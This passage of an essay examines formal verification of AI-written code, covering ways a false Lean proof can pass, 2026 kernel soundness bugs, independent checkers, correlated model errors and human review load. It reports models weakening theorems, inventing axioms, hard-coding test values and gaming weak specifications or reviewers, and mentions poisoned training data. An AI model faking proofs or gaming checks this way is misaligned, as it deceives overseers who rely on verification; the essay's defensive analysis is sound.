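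Distributed systems have more places where verified code meets something else, such as a network, a disk or a client program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Each bug came from a false assumption that the verified parts relied on, mostly at the boundary with unverified code. They then built a testing tool for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

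That last figure is the best support for the reply to Fetzer, because it shows that testers can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look. But the tool's designers already knew about the bugs, so the tool might do less well on a system they had never studied.

Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, makes the same point from experience. Antithesis's tests found faults in code that the company had already verified at great expense. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but both studies support his point. The pump still needs a trial with the measuring cylinder after a successful proof, and the trial should concentrate on the proof's assumptions about restarts, late readings, a full memory and a slow motor.

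### How a false proof can pass

All of this assumes that the checker accepted a genuine proof. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never deserve the trust that mathematicians place in their own proofs. Mathematicians read one another's proofs and find the errors, but proofs about programs, in Barwise's summary of the argument, are too long and boring for anyone to want to read. A mechanical checker removes the need for a reader, but trust in the proof then depends heavily on the checker and on how people use it.

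An author can get a worthless proof past a sound checker in several ways, most simply by using a placeholder. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that people can continue with the rest of a file. It adds an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and Lean's reference manual warns that this axiom "can be used to prove anything". The build produces a warning, but in a large project the placeholder may be many files away from the theorem that depends on it.

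An author can also add an axiom openly. Here is a Lean-like version of the pump's clause with one extra line:

```
def threshold := 48800

axiom stays_below : ∀ r, Sum r 3600 ≤ threshold

theorem limit : ∀ r, Sum r 3600 > threshold → motor r = off
```

The axiom looks like a reasonable description of a properly working pump, but it makes the theorem's condition impossible. The theorem is therefore true of any program, including one that never turns the motor off. The early version of CryptoProver also invented axioms to finish its proofs.

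Finally, an author can change the goal. If someone deletes the axiom and changes the first line to 488000, the theorem reads the same, but a program with that threshold satisfies it and never stops the motor in practice, because this pump can deliver at most 36 mL in an hour. Lean also lets a file define its own notation, so an imported file could change what a theorem means without changing its text.

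### Checks against false proofs

Lean's developers recommend a sequence of increasingly strict checks in *Validating a Lean Proof*.

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The file builds without errors or warnings | Catches gaps in this theorem's own proof | Every imported file |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | Catches placeholders and added axioms, including those in imported files | That nobody has tampered with Lean's internal records or the theorem's meaning |
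| Recheck the stored proofs in a separate process | Catches theorems that someone slipped in without the kernel checking them | That the stored files are well formed and the theorem still means what it appears to mean |
| Compare the proved theorem with a trusted copy | Catches an altered goal, and keeps hostile code away from the checker | The trusted copy, the kernel, the comparison tool and the sandbox |

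A sound theorem about ordinary code normally depends on at most three axioms, all standard in Lean's logic. Any other axiom needs an explanation.

The last check uses a tool called comparator. Someone writes a trusted copy of the theorem, without a proof, where the proof's author can't reach it. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do little harm, and exports the result to a plain file. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted copy. For the pump, the trusted copy has to include the definitions of `threshold` and `Sum` as well as the theorem.

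Jason Rute (2025) had proposed a tool of this kind on the Lean community's chat. He wanted it to avoid Lean's own command for listing axioms, since that command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. Other services have adopted similar rules. For example, Axiom Math's *verify proof* rejects a submission that changes a theorem's type, uses an axiom outside the standard set, or contains a placeholder.

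Lean's guidance distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is sensible even if the model has no ill will, because training that rewards accepted proofs can also reward shortcuts. Honest work may seem to need fewer precautions. In an exchange between Rute and Kudryashov (2025), Kudryashov explained that the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library relied on the warning about placeholders and on human reviewers to reject new axioms. He thought this worked well as long as nobody deliberately tried to fool them.

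Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case in which listing the axioms was useful. The security firm was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found an inconsistency in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text. In an extreme case, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both could show that an empty text was not empty. From that contradiction Lean would accept any theorem, including Fermat's, and the editor marked the proof as finished.

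The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and rely on the result, which saves time on long calculations but means the proof also depends on the compiler being correct. The list of axioms included an extra entry for this, so anyone who checked the list would have seen it.

The mismatch could also have caused harm without any false proof. A correctly proved theorem about a program that used this function would have applied to the logical definition, while users would have run the compiled one. The list of axioms doesn't reveal the problem in that case, because the proof is valid. The Lean team fixed the memory fault within about three hours and the rest of the mismatch within five days.

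### Faults in the checkers

None of these checks helps if the kernel accepts an invalid proof. Designers try to make that unlikely by keeping the trusted part small. Slides from the ITP School (2023), a course on proof assistants, describe two ways to do this. A prover can pass every step through a small kernel, or it can write out a complete proof for a simple, separate program to check. Both the kernel and the separate checker can be simple enough for people to verify.

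A soundness fault lets the kernel accept a contradiction, and any statement can then be proved from it. Several such faults were found in 2026, many with the help of AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to find seven faults in Rocq, which the proofs of CompCert, of Monad's fee-solvency property and of Anthropic's 239 entry points all use. The faults mean that Rocq could have accepted an invalid proof if it was strange enough, though they don't show that any of those theorems is false.

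The best-known case in Lean concerned the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof relied on a missing check in the kernel. When processing certain nested data types, the kernel dropped part of the definition before the type checker reached it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in the underlying logic, in an account excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.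 According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, Comparator would not have helped.

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had left out, but the copy in use was a week old and still had an unrelated fault that its developers had just fixed. The part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that old versions of nanoda would wrongly accept.

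A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another fault, which did not affect comparator, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026. The August release made twelve changes to strengthen the kernel and related code. Five repaired soundness faults, two of which could get past comparator. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more faults, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

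Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* comments on the Collatz case from the perspective of Isabelle, another long-established proof assistant, and notes that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle too.

The September faults all needed deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz disproof had to send a definition directly to the kernel because Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected it. An engineer writing a normal proof about a pump is very unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident. A company can block the known ways of exploiting these faults with little effort if it accepts only ordinary source text from an AI author, with no programs that construct definitions for the kernel, and builds that text itself.

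### What a second checker adds

Lean's developers recommend rechecking important proofs with an independent kernel. Lean has at least four kernels: the official one, written in C++; nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust; and lean4lean, written in Lean. If one kernel rejects a proof that another accepts, at least one of them has a fault, and developers can use that proof to look for it.

How much this helps depends on whether the checkers fail separately. Their record in 2026 is mixed.

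| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| July: part of a nested data type escaped checking | Lean4lean had the same fault, because its developers had ported that code from the official kernel. Nanoda did not. |
| September: the answer to a question could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both known false proofs. |
| September: the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify a term | Nanoda accepted the false proof too. Lean4lean is thought not to have the fault. |
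| September: a counter in the runtime could overflow | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe. |

The table shows what makes two checkers independent in practice. Writing them in different programming languages protects against faults in the runtime, but any code copied from one to the other still carries its faults. Two teams can also make the same mistake separately, as apparently happened with the skipped safeguard.

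The usual argument for a second checker is a multiplication. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the faulty proofs that people write by accident. If the errors are unrelated, both checkers accept only one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

The odds are different when an author searches for gaps, because the author needs only one text that passes both checkers. The risk then depends on whether each checker has a fault the author can find and whether one text can exploit both faults. If each checker has a findable fault with probability one half, independently of the other, then both have one with probability one quarter, far more than one in a million. The Collatz disproof did combine two unrelated faults, and each Lean release that summer fixed soundness faults present in the previous one.

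Kumar believes the timing of the two faults was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had read the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such a fault. Either explanation casts doubt on the multiplication, because a model could use bug reports to target outdated checkers or find faults itself by examining each checker in turn.

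De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same events, because the disproof needed two separate faults. A second checker therefore made it harder to produce, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This is a good reason to run several checkers and keep them all current. The same models also help defenders, who received these reports and fixed the faults quickly. Nobody knows how many faults remain, or whether repairs will outpace the search for new ones.

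A stronger safeguard is to prove the result again in a different proof assistant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials. The counterexample had come out of work with an AI model. Verifications in Lean appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it separately in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. A proof that exploits a fault in Lean's kernel would not work in Isabelle, which has a different logic and language. Someone also has to write the statement again for Isabelle, which gives a second chance to notice a mistake in it.

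The counterexample was a single explicit formula, so a second proof was mostly a calculation. Few companies would pay to repeat millions of lines of proof about a software library. They could still repeat the proofs for the few clauses where an error would hurt someone, such as the pump's dose limit. For everything else, they can keep the finished proofs and rerun them whenever a checker's developers fix a bug. A proof that depended on the bug will then fail, and a valid proof should pass, perhaps after small adjustments for the new version.

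## Which verification steps depend on who wrote the code

A proof checker applies the same rules whether an experienced engineer or a language model wrote the proof. Some computer scientists conclude that nobody needs to read AI-written code if it comes with a proof. Who wrote the code matters more in testing and code review, because people developed those methods to catch the mistakes that human programmers make.

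### The argument that the author does not matter

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that a model's hallucinations do no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expects people to stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they rarely look at the machine code from a compiler. Two months later, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, made a similar case for trusting a small kernel and nothing else about the AI. (He is Lean's chief architect, and much of the essay promotes Lean.) The conclusion that people need not read proved code depends on five premises:

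1. Whether a proof is valid does not depend on who wrote it.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The proof is about the program that will run and the specification that people approved.
4. The specification covers everything that people want from the program.
5. People have no reason to read the code except to find out whether it is correct.

Only premise 1 holds without conditions, because a step either follows from the rules of the logic or it doesn't. Premise 2 is nearly always true, and the exceptions are kernel faults like those of 2026. Premise 3 needs a separate check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so someone has to compare the proved statement with a trusted copy.

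Premise 4 is the most likely to fail, and both writers accept that the specification is now the hard part. De Moura imagines a model that rewrites an encryption library and adds a branch that depends on the secret key. The output is still correct, so every test passes, but an attacker can learn about the key by timing the program. As he says, requiring a proof of constant running time would expose the fault. Proving only that the output is correct would miss it. Similarly, a proof of the pump's dose limit doesn't rule out a function like `send_usage`. Who wrote the code therefore matters only for behavior that the specification doesn't cover.

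The comparison with a compiler is only partly right. A compiler starts from source code that already determines almost everything the program does. A specification usually determines much less, so people have more reason to check how the model filled in the rest. As for premise 5, programmers also read code to learn how to change it, and Spiwack had to read his verified SAT solver to see whether it was needlessly slow.

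Tan's experiment, in which models earned high scores by exploiting weak specifications, contradicts De Moura's further claim that nobody can game a proof. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues are more careful in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. They see only two ways to game a proof, through a fault in the kernel or a specification that fails to capture what people want, and they consider only the second a practical threat. The kernel faults of 2026 make that too optimistic. They also argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the property that tests only illustrate with examples. Reviewers may still disagree about whether the specification captures the intent, but not about what it means.

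The argument does support the narrower conclusion that people need not read the code to learn whether it meets its specification. De Moura adds one condition about authorship, which is that the company selling the AI should not also control the verifier, because it would have a conflict of interest. With an open-source kernel, the hospital can run the check itself.

### Sorting the steps of an aviation standard

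Most verification steps are not proofs. DO-178C, guidance for airborne software from the standards organization RTCA, lists many of them, and regulators have recognized it since 2013. It assigns software to levels by the worst effect a fault could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). At Level A, a company has to meet 71 objectives, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. A supplement, DO-333, explains how to use formal methods to meet some of them.

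In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They separated objectives about the software itself from objectives that justify confidence in the evidence, such as those for planning and version tracking. The table below instead groups the steps by what each one relies on, which DO-178C does not do. In DO-178C, high-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.

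| What the step relies on | Examples from DO-178C | Examples from DO-333 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the product** | A test gives the required result. The finished program is compatible with the computer it will run on. | A sound tool proves that the code complies with its low-level requirements. |
| **The author's reasons, competence or process** | The author justifies departures from the company's standard for requirements, and explains any requirement that does not come from a higher level. The team follows its plans. | Engineers justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis. |
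| **Independence between author and checker** | At Levels A and B, someone other than the developer confirms that the high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements, that the code complies with the low-level ones, and that the tests exercise enough of the code. | A reviewer confirms that a formal statement means the same as the requirement. |

Steps that rely only on the product remain just as valid when a model writes the code. If the measuring cylinder shows 8 mL, the pump is faulty no matter who programmed it. Some steps belong in two rows, though. A test result is a fact about the product, but people usually infer from passing tests that the program also works on other inputs. That inference depends on how someone chose the tests, so DO-178C requires independence as well at the higher levels.

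Steps that rely on the author's reasons need more thought. An engineer who set the pump's threshold to 4.88 mL can explain that she subtracted the sensor's error and the motor's delay from 5 mL. A model can write the same explanation, and a reviewer can check the subtraction in either case, so an explanation that stands on its own is as good from a model as from a person. But reviewers also use the explanation to judge what else the engineer considered. If she allowed for the motor's delay, she probably also thought about what happens after a battery change. The same inference is riskier with a model, which may get a difficult calculation right and then miss something that any pump engineer would know. A model's account of how it produced the code may also be inaccurate, just as agents' descriptions of their changes do not always match the changes.

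It is hard to tell whether many of DO-178C's objectives depend on who wrote the code, because nobody recorded why they were included. Holloway and Graydon found that neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why particular objectives are enough to justify a conclusion. The committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed but often disagreed about why. An airline supplier that wants to drop or replace an objective for AI-written code would first have to work out that objective's purpose.

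### Separate authors with the same mistakes

According to LDRA, a tool vendor, independence in DO-178C means that different people or teams develop and verify the software. The standard also allows a tool to do the verifier's work. By Rapita Systems' count, 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A require independence, compared with 5 of 26 at Level D, where a fault would have only minor effects.

A programmer who misunderstands a requirement will probably repeat the misunderstanding in her tests, while a second person writing the tests may have understood it correctly. How much this helps depends on how often two people make the same mistake, which is more often than one might expect.

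Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

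Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical reason a year earlier in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others, so authors who have never met tend to fail in the same places. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x:

```
chance that one program fails        = average of θ(x)
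chance that two programs both fail   = average of θ(x)²
independence would predict             (average of θ(x))²
```

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of the pump's possible histories include a battery change, that half of all authors get those histories wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5% of histories on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one history in 40,000, but they actually both fail on one in 400.

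If a model makes a certain mistake every time, θ(x) is 1 for the inputs affected, and a second program from the same model fails on those inputs too. Using a different model helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, unrelated errors would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

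These studies mostly used questions with fixed answers, so they don't show how often two models would miss the same fault in a program. Councilman and colleagues provide a closer example, in which six models all copied a file in the wrong direction. A hospital that has one model write the pump's code and another review it should expect some benefit, but it shouldn't multiply the two models' error rates to estimate how often a fault will get past both.

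### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Suppose a model takes "in any hour" to mean a clock hour, writes the pump's code accordingly and then writes a test. The test gives 5 mL at 9:40 and passes only if the pump refuses a request at 9:50 and delivers a dose at 10:05. The faulty code passes. If the code is later corrected, it will refuse the dose at 10:05 and fail the test, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might then put the fault back.

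De Moura points out that tests can't expose a wrong assumption that they share with the code. He thinks proof avoids this problem because wrong assumptions turn into proof obligations that the model can't prove. This happens only if the specification doesn't make the same assumption.

The remedy is to take some of the information in the test from a source other than the code and its author. A nurse could write the expected doses from the hospital's rule without seeing the program. Published test data for an encryption standard has the same advantage. A fuzzer isn't affected by the model's mistake about the requirement either, since it doesn't use the requirement, but for the same reason it can't detect that the dose at 10:05 is wrong.

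Amrollahi and colleagues examined six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. In each case, the project's tests had accepted the faulty code. The researchers wrote a Lean specification from each problem report and showed that the repaired code satisfied it and the faulty code did not.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function was supposed to list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. The mistake makes no difference if the sequence is already sorted, but for [1, 0] the function accepted [1, 0], where nothing has moved. The specification takes one sentence: every candidate the function accepts differs from the original in every position.

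The examples show that a short specification can express a property that a project's tests covered badly, but not that anyone would have written that specification before the bug was found. One extra test with [1, 0] would also have caught the bug. The researchers chose the six examples for clarity from about 20 attempts. The derangement specification is weak, since a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

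They also argue, more generally, that random tests often miss rare bugs. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k random tests is (1 − ε)^k. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests would all pass about 90% of the time. A proof would also cover the inputs that weren't tested. This calculation doesn't show how often such bugs occur in AI-written code. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 small tasks with Lean specifications. In 113 cases the program passed its tests, but the model could neither prove it correct nor find a counterexample within 50 attempts at each. They didn't confirm a counterexample for any program that had passed its tests, and they concede that most of the 113 are probably correct.

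### Human review under load

Human reviewers at least sometimes make different mistakes from models, so they can provide the independent check that a second model can't, but only for code they have time to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

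| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. By these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people were reviewing more, but not enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

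About half of all pull requests, before and after, were approved without any comment. Such an approval satisfies a rule that a second person must agree to each change, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read the code. This is a weakness in any standard that defines independence by who does the checking. The pump's manufacturer could record a separate reviewer for every function, and the records would look the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or ten seconds on `LimitMotor`.

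At the company, which sells customer support software, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-authored change. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or much of the human review may never have caught many. He et al. take the figures only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The reversal count excludes faults that nobody has noticed, and the AI-authored changes may have been safer to begin with. The company's experience is also a poor guide to software for a medical device, where a rare fault could kill a patient before anyone thought of reversing a change.

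Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. This extra attention per change makes the shortage of reviewers worse.

AI review helps with some of the work but also adds to it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no evidence that AI review removes the volume problem. Among developers who received AI-generated comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. The study also found that 79% of developers used AI to understand a change before reviewing it. If the model that explains `note_request` to a reviewer also wrote it, she may read that it "enforces the dose interval" and not check the code herself. Her review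 would then share the model's mistake, even though she didn't write the code.

It makes sense for a company with too few reviewers to spend their time on the specification, on code that no proof covers, and on the domain assumptions, since a machine can check the rest. He et al. similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review.

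### An author trained to pass checks

The mistakes discussed so far have been accidental, but a model may have learned to satisfy the check instead of the requirement. De Moura says that a C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents hard-codes values to pass its tests, and Tan's models did something similar with weak specifications.

Training the author against a checker does the most damage to verification steps that depend on independence. Those steps work because the author's errors have little to do with what the checker overlooks, and the training links the two. For example, the formula (1 − ε)^k, which gives the chance that a program with failure rate ε passes k tests, assumes that the tests were chosen without regard to the fault and that the program was not written to fit them. An author who can see a thousand tests can pass them all with a program that is wrong on every other input.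 Likewise, if a reviewing model's approval earns a reward in training, the author can learn which faults that reviewer misses.

Explanations are also less reliable when a model writes them, because it can learn to give reasons that reviewers accept. Proofs are affected least, because a program with hard-coded answers for a thousand readings can't satisfy a clause that covers every possible reading. To get such a program through, its author would have to find a gap in the specification or a fault in the checker.

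A company can restore some independence by keeping a set of acceptance tests where the model can't read them. The tests lose their value if the company reports every failure back to the model or trains it on the results, because the model can then fit its code to the tests. For the pump, a nurse's list of doses around ten o'clock would be more useful as a final test the model never sees than as a project file it can read.

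De Moura adds that an attacker who tampered with a model's training data could make it insert subtle security faults that the usual tests don't catch. He proposes a formal specification that defines correct behaviour independently of the model, which works for the properties that somebody has thought to specify.

### Qualifying the generator or checking its output

Aviation already has rules for code written by a tool. A company can either verify the code as it would any other, or qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without verifying it. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool at five levels of rigour. A code generator for Level A software must be qualified at the most demanding level, which is roughly as strict as Level A itself, because its mistakes end up in the aircraft. A tool that only checks code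 must be qualified at one of the two least demanding levels, since at worst it misses an existing fault.

A language model is a poor candidate for the first route. Qualifying a code generator at the top level involves stating what it must do, tracing each part to those requirements and testing it thoroughly against them. Nobody can trace a model's billions of learned numbers to requirements. EASA, the European aviation regulator, notes that the behaviour of learned systems in general may be hard to derive from requirements, and that they may be sensitive to model updates. Even if a company qualified a model, it would have to repeat much of the work for the next version, which might come only months later.

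The other route avoids this, because the company can qualify a small proof checker once and change the model as often as it likes. The idea long predates language models. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considers a computer that receives a program from a stranger. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may not write outside their own memory, and the stranger sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiver then works out from the program itself what needs proving and checks that the proof proves it. It doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether someone altered it on the way, because any altered program that passes the check still follows the policy.

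Necula's approach suits AI-written code well, except that some rules can't be reused across programs. An expert can write a rule about memory once because it applies to every program, but a rule about drug doses applies to one kind of pump, and somebody has to write it for that pump.

Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed using a separate tool to check after each run that the compiler's output matches the behavior of the source code, instead of proving the compiler correct for every program. Theorem's rocq-dove does much the same for AI translations from Rocq into Lean. The method needs an exact original for comparison, so it works when a model rewrites an existing program but not when the model starts from a sentence in English.

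At Level A, its strictest level, DO-178C doesn't rely wholly on a compiler's good record, even though most programmers never read compiler output. Rapita Systems explains that if a compiler adds machine code that nobody can trace to the source, the company has to verify the added code.

Verifying the output is cheaper only if machines can do most of it. The company still has to meet all the objectives that apply to ordinary code, including those that require an independent person, and it is short of reviewers. A proof can replace the check that the code complies with its low-level requirements, but not the check that those requirements are the right ones.

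### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Regulators have written much more about AI inside a product than about AI as the author of ordinary code. The pump would contain AI if a learned model chose the patient's dose. But if a model only wrote `LimitMotor`, the pump contains a loop and a comparison, and its behaviour is as fixed as if a person had written them.

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI covers systems based on supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's announcement of a new draft of its concept paper (2026) describes further AI techniques and more highly automated operations but doesn't mention AI-written code. The FDA's draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled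 Device Software Functions* (2025), likewise concerns devices that contain AI.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and to assign responsibility clearly. The roadmap doesn't discuss code review, but this principle implies that a second model reviewing AI-written code can't count as the separate person DO-178C calls for. The model would be a verification tool, so the company would have to qualify it or have someone check its reviews. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* finds no FAA rule or advisory circular on AI-based aircraft design. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold AI output to the existing safety requirements and not to accept it in place of engineering judgment.

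Standards bodies are developing more specific rules. Slides from a June 2026 workshop by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI that its developers plan to publish at the end of 2026. The main safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, already has a comparable rule for tools in general. It requires less evidence about a tool if later steps are likely to catch the tool's errors. A carmaker that uses a model to write braking software could rely on this rule, but it would have to show that its tests and reviews catch the mistakes that models make, which may differ from those its engineers make.

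## When people cannot read or write the model

A hospital that doesn't read the pump's code still has to read its specification and domain assumptions. People who work on formal methods often assume that readers can do this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that described specifications in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, as understandable to people. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

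### A test of legibility

A specification is legible if a competent reader can find errors in it in the time available. A company could measure this as follows:

1. Engineers plant errors in copies of a specification that they believe to be correct. For the pump, they might change 4.88 to 5, reset the total on the clock hour, or delete a "not".
2. Each reader gets the requirement, one copy of the specification and a time limit. Some readers get an unaltered copy.
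3. Each reader decides whether the copy contains an error and, if so, points to it.

```
legibility = planted errors found / planted errors
```

The unaltered copies are necessary because a reader who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The result applies only to the kind of reader and the time limit in the test. Pump engineers might find nine errors in ten within an hour, while nurses with the same text might find three. (Altering a program tests its specification, whereas altering the specification tests its readers.)

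The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose readers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 4 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, readers have found about 80% of them, so the specification had about 5 real errors and about one remains. This estimate is probably too low, because the specification's author has already missed the real errors and they may be harder to see.

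Asking readers for their opinion takes less work, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an error. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in ACSL, a specification language for C programs, rated specifications from 1 to 5 for how well they explained a program and captured its purpose. The AI-written specifications scored about as well as the reference ones. The clock-hour clause is short and clear, so it would probably score well too. In a report on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to check it against a user's intent.

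Readers can score badly because the text is too long to read in the time allowed or because its notation is misleading. Scores can't be used to detect a requirement that has no adequate formal statement, because then the unaltered copy is wrong too.

### Long proofs and long specifications

In August 2026, Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of mostly autonomous work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* puts it at about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. An even longer proof followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It has about 17 million lines. Nobody is going to read either proof, but people can still read what each one proves:

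```
Fermat:   for all positive whole numbers a, b, c and every whole number n > 2,
          aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Riemann:  for every complex number s with zeta(s) = 0,
          either s is one of −2, −4, −6, …
          or the real part of s is 1/2
```

People wrote only the one-line goal of the Fermat proof. According to Anthropic, the comparator tool confirmed that this goal matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Claude agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. A false intermediate statement could waste time, but it could not make the final theorem false, because a sound kernel would never accept a proof of a false statement. A badly chosen intermediate definition could not change what the final theorem means, since its statement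 mentions only whole numbers.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, looked for cheating without reading the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned roughly 100 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon, but Buzzard had to trust it to flag the right ones.

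The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes more checking because it depends on the definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

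A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. They then ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which partly addresses the kernel faults found earlier in the year. The certificate covers only the statement that the communities compared. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also claims a more general result, and anyone relying on that result would have to compare its statement in the same way.

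Software often lacks such a short statement. Klein and colleagues gave the sizes for seL4, the verified operating system kernel, in a 2009 paper.

| | What people have to read | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line | About 13 million lines |
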